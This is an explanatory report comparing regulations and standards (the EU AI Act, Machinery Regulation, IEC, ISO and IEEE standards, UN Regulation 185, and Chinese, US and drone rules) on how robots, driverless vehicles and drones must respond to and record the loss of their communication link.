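The EU's AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses of AI and AI safety components in some products. The main rule, Article 12 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website), requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so it would not settle whether a robot must log a rejected route or a lost link. Article 19, on the same website, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

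The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties and moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so descriptions of them from before July 2026 are out of date.

| AI system | Source of the logging duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as assigning tasks to workers based on their behaviour | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | From 2 December 2027 |
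| Safety components in products still fully under the Act, such as lifts | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in machinery, including most industrial robots | Additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Articles 12 and 19 are not among them. The European Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect these articles and others, such as the duty to report serious incidents. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the additions apply, the relevant recording duties for a robot's safety components are those already in the Machinery Regulation.

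The amendments also clarify that AI software used only for convenience, automation or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Suppose a neural network chooses the warehouse robot's routes, and a safety supervisor with fixed rules catches every dangerous command. The manufacturer could argue that the network is not a safety component because its errors do not endanger anyone, and that the supervisor is not AI. If the authorities agreed, neither would fall under the new logging rules, so adding the supervisor could reduce the records that the law requires.

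The fleet manager may need a separate assessment. If it also assigns tasks to human workers based on their behaviour, it could count as a listed sensitive use, and Articles 12 and 19 would apply to it directly from December 2027. The law might then require more detailed logs from the central controller than from the robot.

### When a wireless control falls silent

IEC 60204-1, a widely used standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sets rules for loss of wireless control. The machine must monitor the connection continuously or at suitable intervals. The operator must receive a warning before control is lost, for instance when the signal weakens or the battery runs low. If control is lost for longer than the risk assessment allows, the machine must begin to stop automatically. It may first move to a predetermined condition if stopping at once would be dangerous. When the signal returns,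 the machine must not restart until somebody takes a deliberate action, such as pressing a start button.

IEC 62745 adds detailed requirements for wireless links between a machine and an operator's control station, such as a handheld unit for driving a crane. It does not cover wireless links between other parts of a machine. The standard would apply to a handheld unit for driving the warehouse robot out of an aisle, but probably not to the link that carries the fleet manager's orders. If the handheld unit and the fleet manager use the same radio, one failure can trigger two different responses, and the manufacturer has to specify which takes priority.

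Both standards are meant to ensure a safe response, but neither requires a record that would explain it. A robot that stops correctly when its handheld unit loses contact could comply without storing the time of the last valid signal.

### Safety messages over an untrusted network

A site may want to send an emergency stop over the same Wi-Fi that carries orders to its robots. IEC 61784-3 sets out how to do this without certifying every access point and cable. Malm and colleagues quote its definition of a *black channel*, a communication system in which some parts lack evidence that they were designed or validated to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. In a *white channel*, all the relevant hardware and software meet that standard.

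With a black channel, the network only carries the message, and the sender and receiver do the safety checks. These checks are similar to the ones that decide whether a message may restart a watchdog. The standard's term for detecting late, repeated, lost or misordered messages is *timeliness*. If the checks fail, the receiver switches to its safe state, which for an emergency stop normally means stopping the machine.

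The checksum has to be long enough for the job. Suppose a robot receives ten safety messages a second and 1% arrive corrupted, or 360 an hour. A 32-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 4.3 billion cases, so the robot would accept a corrupted message at a rate of

360 / 2³² = 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

With a 32-bit checksum, a failure occurs about once in 1,400 years, which may still be too often. Safety integrity level 2, the second lowest of four, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours for the whole safety function. Designers usually reserve only 1% of this for communication, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The 32-bit checksum's failure rate is about eight times that limit, while a 40-bit checksum would reduce it to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

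A black channel does not make the network more reliable. If the Wi-Fi fails once an hour, the emergency-stop receiver will stop the robot once an hour. Sites where this is unacceptable need a better network or a safety function that runs entirely on board. The receiver already determines which check failed, so logging the result would help an investigator distinguish a silent network from a corrupted message.

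### Arms, trucks and the robots between them

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial arms, and new editions of both parts appeared in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers complete applications, including the gripper, workpiece and surrounding cell. The new editions are more explicit about which safety functions a robot needs and incorporate much of the earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace.

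The most relevant device for link loss is the *teach pendant*, the handheld unit a worker uses to move and program an arm from close by. The 2011 edition already required an arm under manual control to make a protective stop if a wireless pendant lost contact, and it did not allow the arm to restart automatically when contact returned. If an arm instead loses its link to a cloud model that only suggests its next task, it can hold its position, provided that its on-board safety functions do not rely on the cloud.

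ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, which would normally include robots that carry shelves. It requires a truck to have a highly reliable system for detecting people in its path. The brakes must work when power fails and stop the truck within its detection range. These functions are on the truck, so they continue when the fleet manager is unreachable. If a site relied on the fleet manager for safety, for example to keep trucks out of an aisle while people work there, the communication link between them would become part of a safety function and need the kind of protection IEC 61784-3 describes.

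The American R15.08 standard covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1, from 2020, is for manufacturers, and Part 2, from 2023, is for companies that install the robots. The standard distinguishes mobile platforms without attachments, those with attachments such as conveyors, and those with robot arms. An arm complicates the response to link loss, because the base can stop while the arm still holds a heavy object over the aisle.

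BSI's *ISO/NP 26058-1 Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, a proposal for a new standard, explains that ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of an arm that travels, while ISO 3691-4 does not cover fitting an arm to a truck. The proposed standard would fill this gap for workplaces closed to the public. It excludes remotely driven robots, commercial floor-cleaning robots and robots that must actively balance. One warehouse network could therefore connect robots covered by three or four different standards. The site's risk assessment has to make sure that the robots' responses to a network failure do not conflict.

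### Service robots and robots that must balance

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal-care robots: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movement, and robots that carry people. It treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a separate hazard, so the manufacturer has to consider, for example, what happens if a robot mistakes a glass door for open space. By 2025 ISO was revising the standard to cover service robots more generally.

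Stopping safely may be harder in a home than in a factory. If a walking aid loses its link and locks its wheels, the person leaning on it may fall. The Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous situations is therefore a better guide than a rule to stop. A home also has no control room or trained staff, so the robot has to warn the user directly. The regulation requires an audible or visible warning if a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people.

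Two-legged robots and others that must balance have no standard of their own. The BSI page lists ISO 25785-1 as a separate proposal for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", and ISO's working group was drafting it in 2025. Cutting motor power can make such a robot fall, so the working group has to decide what else counts as a safe state. Spot can sit down before its motor power is cut, but this requires enough battery, free floor space and working balance control.

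A humanoid robot that lowers itself to the floor before cutting power to its motors could comply with the Machinery Regulation. The regulation normally requires machines to cut power to the motors after a stop, but it allows an operational stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains that state. It also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary. The manufacturer would still have to show that the movement is safe when a person is standing beside the robot. For an audit, the robot should log when it started to lower itself, when it reached a stable posture and when it cut the power. If it fell, these times would show whether it lost its balance before or after the motors switched off.

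### Designing and testing the fallback

IEEE 7009, published in 2024, gives developers methods for designing fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous systems of all kinds and assessing how well they work. Because it is not specific to robots, it has no rule on whether a warehouse robot should stop within 3 m or drive on to the next bay. It is more useful for checking that a manufacturer identified the possible failures, chose a response to each and tested it.

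ASTM F3243 is a standard practice that describes how to impair communications deliberately while an automated ground vehicle carries out a task. A tester could have the robot drive a course with a normal connection, then with delayed messages, and then with the link cut. The practice is meant for use with other ASTM test methods, such as those for navigation, and does not set pass criteria.

If the warehouse robot responds correctly to a cut link in all 30 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. A laboratory can easily automate these tests on an empty course, but it should vary the robot's speed, load and position, since 300 identical runs would reveal little about how a loaded robot behaves in a junction. The tester should also check the log after each run, because a robot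 can respond correctly to a lost link but fail to record its response.

### Rules that require a reason

Annex III explicitly requires a machine to give reasons in only one provision. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This requirement falls under ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It concerns future actions and does not require the machine to store the explanation. Operators would not see a message during an outage if it appeared only on the central controller's screen, so the robot would need its own display, lights or voice.

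IEEE 7001, published in 2021, goes much further by defining levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups of people, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, a middle level calls for a function that briefly explains what the system has just done, and the next level also lets them ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. For investigators, the higher levels call for a recorder that stores the system's decisions and the reasons for them. Alan Winfield, who co-proposed the ethical black box, chaired the group that wrote the standard.

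IEEE 7001 does not require the highest level of transparency for every robot, since a vacuum cleaner needs less than a machine that lifts patients. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard without recording the reasons for a robot's actions. A buyer who wants those reasons should specify the level of transparency for investigators in the contract, and require that the functions providing it still work when the robot loses contact with its controller. HEXAR shows that a robot can answer "why" questions on local hardware. The contract should also require evidence that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the robot's actions, because a plausible but wrong explanation could otherwise appear to meet its terms.

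| Rule | Safe state after link loss | Record | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (binding) | No hazardous situation; remote-controlled machines must stop | Software changes and interventions; safety decisions of self-evolving machines | Planned actions, for operators, where relevant |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (binding, but not directly for safety components in machinery) | Not covered by these articles | Event logs, for at least six months | Not explicitly |
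| IEC 60204-1 and IEC 62745 (voluntary) | Automatic stop, with no automatic restart | No | No |
| IEC 61784-3 (voluntary) | Receiver detects the error and switches to its safe state | No | No |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4 (voluntary) | Protective stop for a lost wireless pendant; on-board protection for trucks | No incident record | No |
| IEEE 7009 (voluntary) | A fail-safe response that the designer chooses and tests | Evidence from design and testing | No |
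| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | No | Yes, at higher levels for investigators | Yes, at higher levels |

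## Safety rules for driverless vehicles and drones

Driverless vehicles and drones move among the public, so governments usually decide in advance which ones may operate and under what conditions. Road-vehicle rules mostly cover loss of contact with the controller through broader duties to stop safely and record events. Drone rules tend to address it directly, because a drone that loses contact is still in the air.

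### A UN rule built on the safety case

UN Regulation No. 185 sets common conditions for approving self-driving vehicles. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted it in June 2026, along with a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

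After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the text of the regulation to the countries in the underlying agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Approval depends more on documents and audits than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). The central document is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

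An investigator therefore needs the safety case as well as the car's log. Suppose the safety case states that a car that loses its link drives to the next hard shoulder, but the log shows that the car stopped in its lane beside a free shoulder. In that case, the car departed from its approved design, even if nobody was hurt.

### Where the car may stop

The regulation calls the minimal risk condition the *mitigated risk condition*. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish features that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over when asked, from features that do not. If the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must reach the mitigated risk condition by itself. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering association SAE proposed guidance that both kinds of feature must aim for a safe location when they leave their operational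 design domain, so having a person on board would not justify stopping somewhere less safe.

The drafters have not settled what makes a location safe. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UNECE papers, lists a Canadian proposal from September 2026 that would name the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as possible resting positions. Under that proposal, a car stopped in a traffic lane could still have reached its mitigated risk condition. In July, experts working on the official guidance removed a passage about the choice of stopping place and postponed work on cases where that choice contributes to a collision before the vehicle has moved on. The rear-end collisions during the Wuhan outage raised this problem.

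### When remote support does not arrive

The draft submitted for the June vote mentioned remote support 19 times but defined only *remote termination*, according to UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Remote termination disables the driving system until somebody lifts the block. In draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean help with decisions, such as those about manoeuvres, while the vehicle keeps driving itself. This is close to remote assistance.

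GlobalAutoRegs reports that remote assistance and connectivity are among the items that the first version of the regulation did not address. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how long a car may wait for an answer before it starts a fallback, and defend that choice in the safety case. In October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested new requirements for vehicles that do not receive the remote support they expect. The unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes a proposed timetable for amending the regulation, with the first drafts due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, so the new requirements are unlikely to arrive soon.

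### The required recorder

With no human driver, the only account of a collision could come from the automated driving system, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes. Regulation No. 185 therefore requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. Ordinary crash recorders would miss many relevant events. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) points out that they typically store data only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a cyclist may leave no record.

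UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes the first two parts of the new record. A correction in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) made the images mandatory.

| Part of the record | Content | When the vehicle records it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped events | Switching the driving system on or off, leaving the operational design domain, fallback responses | Whenever they occur |
| Time series | The vehicle's motion and sensor information | Around a trigger such as a collision |
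| Images | Camera images | From 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it |

Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government while the UN group was still choosing the data, also list takeover requests, detected collisions and severe failures of the driving system, sensors or vehicle. Their time series would include the operator's control inputs, conditions around the vehicle and the state of its systems.

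How much an investigator can learn about a lost link depends on which events trigger image recording. Chen and Hynd give a fallback as one example of a trigger, while the UNECE guidance mentions collisions. If only collisions trigger recording, investigators will have event times but no images when a fleet stops in the road without hitting anything.

Even images triggered by a fallback may not cover the whole manoeuvre. If a car takes 30 seconds to reach a hard shoulder after starting its fallback, the images end 23 seconds before it gets there. If it stops in its lane and another driver hits it a minute later, the collision triggers a second set of images, but this set starts 53 seconds after the stop, so neither set shows what the car's cameras saw when it came to rest.

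The rules for lorries' crash recorders also use triggers such as sudden deceleration and the vehicle's last stop. OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, call these unreliable signs of a crash in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). They say sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that has to keep time series for several months. They would rely on detected collisions, with either an optional airbag trigger or a new independent one. This would save storage, but a lorry that brakes hard after losing contact with its controller and hits nothing might then leave no time series.

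The group that wrote the recorder requirements also works on ordinary crash recorders. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that in February the group agreed that rollovers should be recorded from 2.5 seconds before the event to 0.3 seconds after it. The group also agreed on wording for power and communication failures, but had not decided whether the storage should resist fire.

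### What happened, but not why

According to Chen and Hynd, the time series shows what happened and how the automated driving system (ADS) responded. An investigator can compare the response with the safety case to find out whether the car behaved as its manufacturer had promised. The time series is valuable evidence for an audit, but it is not a reason trace. A record of a fallback at 20:57:10, followed by braking, does not by itself show whether a watchdog expired, a sensor failed or an update went wrong, or which safer stopping places the planner rejected.

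With present designs, it may be impossible to find out why a vehicle made some of its decisions. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on *end-to-end* driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan was concerned that these systems give limited insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the root cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering specific requirements. In the meantime, manufacturers could voluntarily store what investigators need to rerun the model.

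Data from driverless vehicles should be easier to access than data from many warehouse robots. Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether it is stored on the vehicle or elsewhere.

The European Union already requires ordinary crash recorders to record if a sensor was not working, so an investigator can tell a broken sensor from one that measured zero.

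### The EU's limits on remote operators

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes between hubs, and automated parking.

A *remote intervention operator* may not drive the vehicle. The operator may request a minimal risk manoeuvre or, while the vehicle is stationary, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also request that the vehicle move itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. This could clear a blocked lane, but it requires a working link, so the first stopping place matters most when the link is still down.

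The regulation includes connectivity problems among the "critical scenarios" that can lead to emergency operation. The manufacturer's application for approval must describe any off-board systems the vehicle needs, its fallback strategy and the conditions under which it asks a remote operator for help. An investigator could compare these descriptions with the vehicle's log, as with a UN safety case. The technical annex also requires a record of events such as requests to the remote operator, the operator's input and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre. These entries would help an investigator tell whether a request was lost or the operator was slow to answer it.

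The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year, but the Commission considered it appropriate to lift this limit for parking systems. These systems may drive the car at up to 30 km/h and rely on sensors in the building. The manufacturer must ensure that information from outside the car is available, compatible and secure. A sensible design would still stop the car if it lost this information.

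The amendment also covers positioning errors that briefly make a car appear to have left its permitted area. If the system then confirms that the car is still inside, the car may continue its trip immediately. The log should keep both the wrong position and the correction so that an investigator can see why the car paused.

### China's more detailed rules

China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, is more specific about where to stop. Level 3 systems need a person who can take over, while Level 4 systems do not. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

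If the person in a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. The system cannot be reactivated until someone restarts the vehicle. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on the severity of the failure. Both vehicles must turn on their hazard lights.

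This gives an auditor a clearer test than the UN text. If a Level 4 taxi loses its link and stops in the lane while its sensors, steering and brakes still work, its operator would have to explain why it stopped there. To do so, the operator would need a record of how severe the failure was and of any roadside space the car detected.

A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, has required a data recorder since January 2026. Like the UN recorder, it records time-stamped events and more detailed data around incidents such as collisions. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* adds that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court authorised courts to demand "true and complete" event data from manufacturers, sellers and operators when needed to establish the cause of a crash. An injured person depends on both rules, because a court order helps only if the data still exists.

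Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require an immobilised driverless vehicle to make a minimal-risk response and the operator to dispatch staff to it within 15 minutes. By default, each vehicle has its own remote safety officer, but one officer may cover up to three vehicles with approval.

At Shanghai's minimum ratio, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 officers on duty, compared with the roughly 70 assistance agents Waymo had for a fleet of that size. The jobs are not identical, but Shanghai's ratio would leave much more capacity for a sudden rise in requests. The extra officers would not help if the link failed. The recovery duty would still help in that case, but an operator with ten crews could not send one to each of 100 cars that stopped at the same time.

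Other Chinese cities allow different forms of control. Chongqing's law, in force since November 2026, explicitly allows remote takeover through a cloud platform. An investigator there may have to establish who was driving when the link failed. The EU largely avoids this question by banning remote driving.

### Federal gaps and California's permits

The United States has no federal standard for what a driverless car must do after losing its link. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet general safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. Recent changes have focused on removing obstacles. Covington's *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026) counts 14 final rules in June that removed obsolete text from the standards. Commenters had earlier objected to NHTSA about requirements for manual controls.

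The UN's parallel text could eventually fill part of this gap. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that countries in the agreement are expected to start incorporating some or all of such a text into their own rules, unless they give written notice that they cannot. NHTSA has also begun updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters cover remote assistance, data recording and behaviour after a crash, and comments are open until 31 July 2027.

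Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, so a fleet that blocks a city centre without crashing could be absent from the federal crash data. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew the reporting programme with fewer requirements.

California regulates more closely through its permits. During early testing, a test driver in the car is the fallback. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this driver must be able to take over immediately. For driverless testing, the state's rules call for a communication link that gives remote staff the car's location and status and lets them talk to passengers.

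Since July 2026, California law has let emergency officials send companies a message marking an area that their driverless cars must avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out of the area. A car that has lost its link to the company would not receive that instruction. To judge the response, an investigator needs to know when the company sent the instruction and when each car received it.

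California also requires vehicles approved for public use to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 417 m in 30 seconds, compared with 97 m in the UN's seven seconds of images. A 30-second record would usually include the entire fallback if it ended in a crash, but it would miss the choice of stopping place if the crash came a minute after the vehicle stopped.

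### Lost-link procedures for drones

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules. The pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight, check the control link before take-off and make sure the drone will not pose an undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. The rules do not specify whether the drone should then hover, return or land.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter conditions for drones that need a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design. Its 2022 criteria for the Matternet M2 delivery drone require the aircraft to respond automatically and immediately to a lost link by making a predetermined flight, entering a holding pattern, landing or terminating the flight. The flight manual must describe this response and state when the link is too weak to ensure remote control. The design must prevent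 take-off when the link is that weak, or the manual must prohibit it. An investigator can then compare the log with the response that the manufacturer chose in advance.

Flights beyond the pilot's sight have usually needed a waiver or an exemption. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule to replace these case-by-case approvals. Under the proposal, highly automated drones would fly their routes while a flight coordinator monitored them, so a drone that lost its link would be unsupervised but could still steer itself. Operators would also share their planned routes through data services to keep drones apart. If a drone is meant to return home when it loses contact, its plan must also account for the return route, because the drone may be unable to negotiate a new one.

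EU product rules require drones in classes C1 to C3, which include many consumer models, to have a reliable and predictable method of recovering a lost link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. For a standard type of flight beyond the pilot's sight, the EU requires a class C6 drone. This drone must warn the pilot when the link is likely to fail, and again when it has failed. It must also have a way to end the flight that is independent of the normal flight controls. If the pilot has to trigger this over a radio link, the failure that disabled the first link should not also disable this one.

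Riskier flights need an individual authorisation. Under the usual risk assessment, called SORA, the planned flight area is surrounded by a contingency volume, where the drone can still recover, for example by returning home. A buffer on the ground extends beyond this volume in case the drone comes down. A simple starting rule is to make the buffer at least as wide as the drone's flight height, so a drone flying at 100 m needs a buffer of at least 100 m. The log should record when the drone entered the contingency volume and which procedure it started.

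Large remotely piloted aircraft may share airspace with airliners, so air traffic controllers need to know where a remotely piloted aircraft will go if it loses its control link. Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention contains international standards for these aircraft, which apply from 26 November 2026. Countries that admit these flights expect the operator to submit its lost-link procedure in advance. In the United States, the aircraft can transmit transponder code 7400 to signal a lost link, and controllers can then keep other traffic away from its programmed route.

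Accident reports are a poor measure of how often drones lose their links. Under Part 107, a pilot must report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other property, but not a lost link after which the drone flew home safely. The recorded rate also depends on the timeout. Suppose a drone's link has one 10-second gap every 5 hours and one 90-second gap every 100 hours. The operator would count 21 lost links in 100 hours with a 5-second timeout, but only one with DeltaQuad's 60-second default.

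The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degrade or fail, they engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected.

### Behaviour, records and access compared

| Rules | Response to a lost link | Required record | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The response justified in the safety case | Events, time series and images | A publicly standardised interface |
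| EU road vehicles | The approved fallback strategy, without remote driving | Events, including contact with the remote operator | Manufacturers report in-service data to authorities |
| Chinese road vehicles | For a minimal-risk stop, the roadside or a safe area if possible | Events and detailed incident data | Courts can demand the data |
| US road vehicles | No specific federal response | California: sensor data from 30 seconds before a collision | Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA |
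| Small US drones | No undue hazard | No flight recorder | The FAA can inspect the records its rules require |
| EU drones, classes C1 to C3 | Recover the link or end the flight predictably | No general crash recorder | Depends on the type of flight and national law |

Aviation rules give accident investigators the strongest rights to evidence. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, investigators have unrestricted access to the wreckage, flight recorders and air traffic records. The annex covers unmanned aircraft only if they have a design or operational approval, so a crash involving a small consumer drone may fall outside it. Investigators may then have only the files on the pilot's phone and whatever data the manufacturer agrees to decode.
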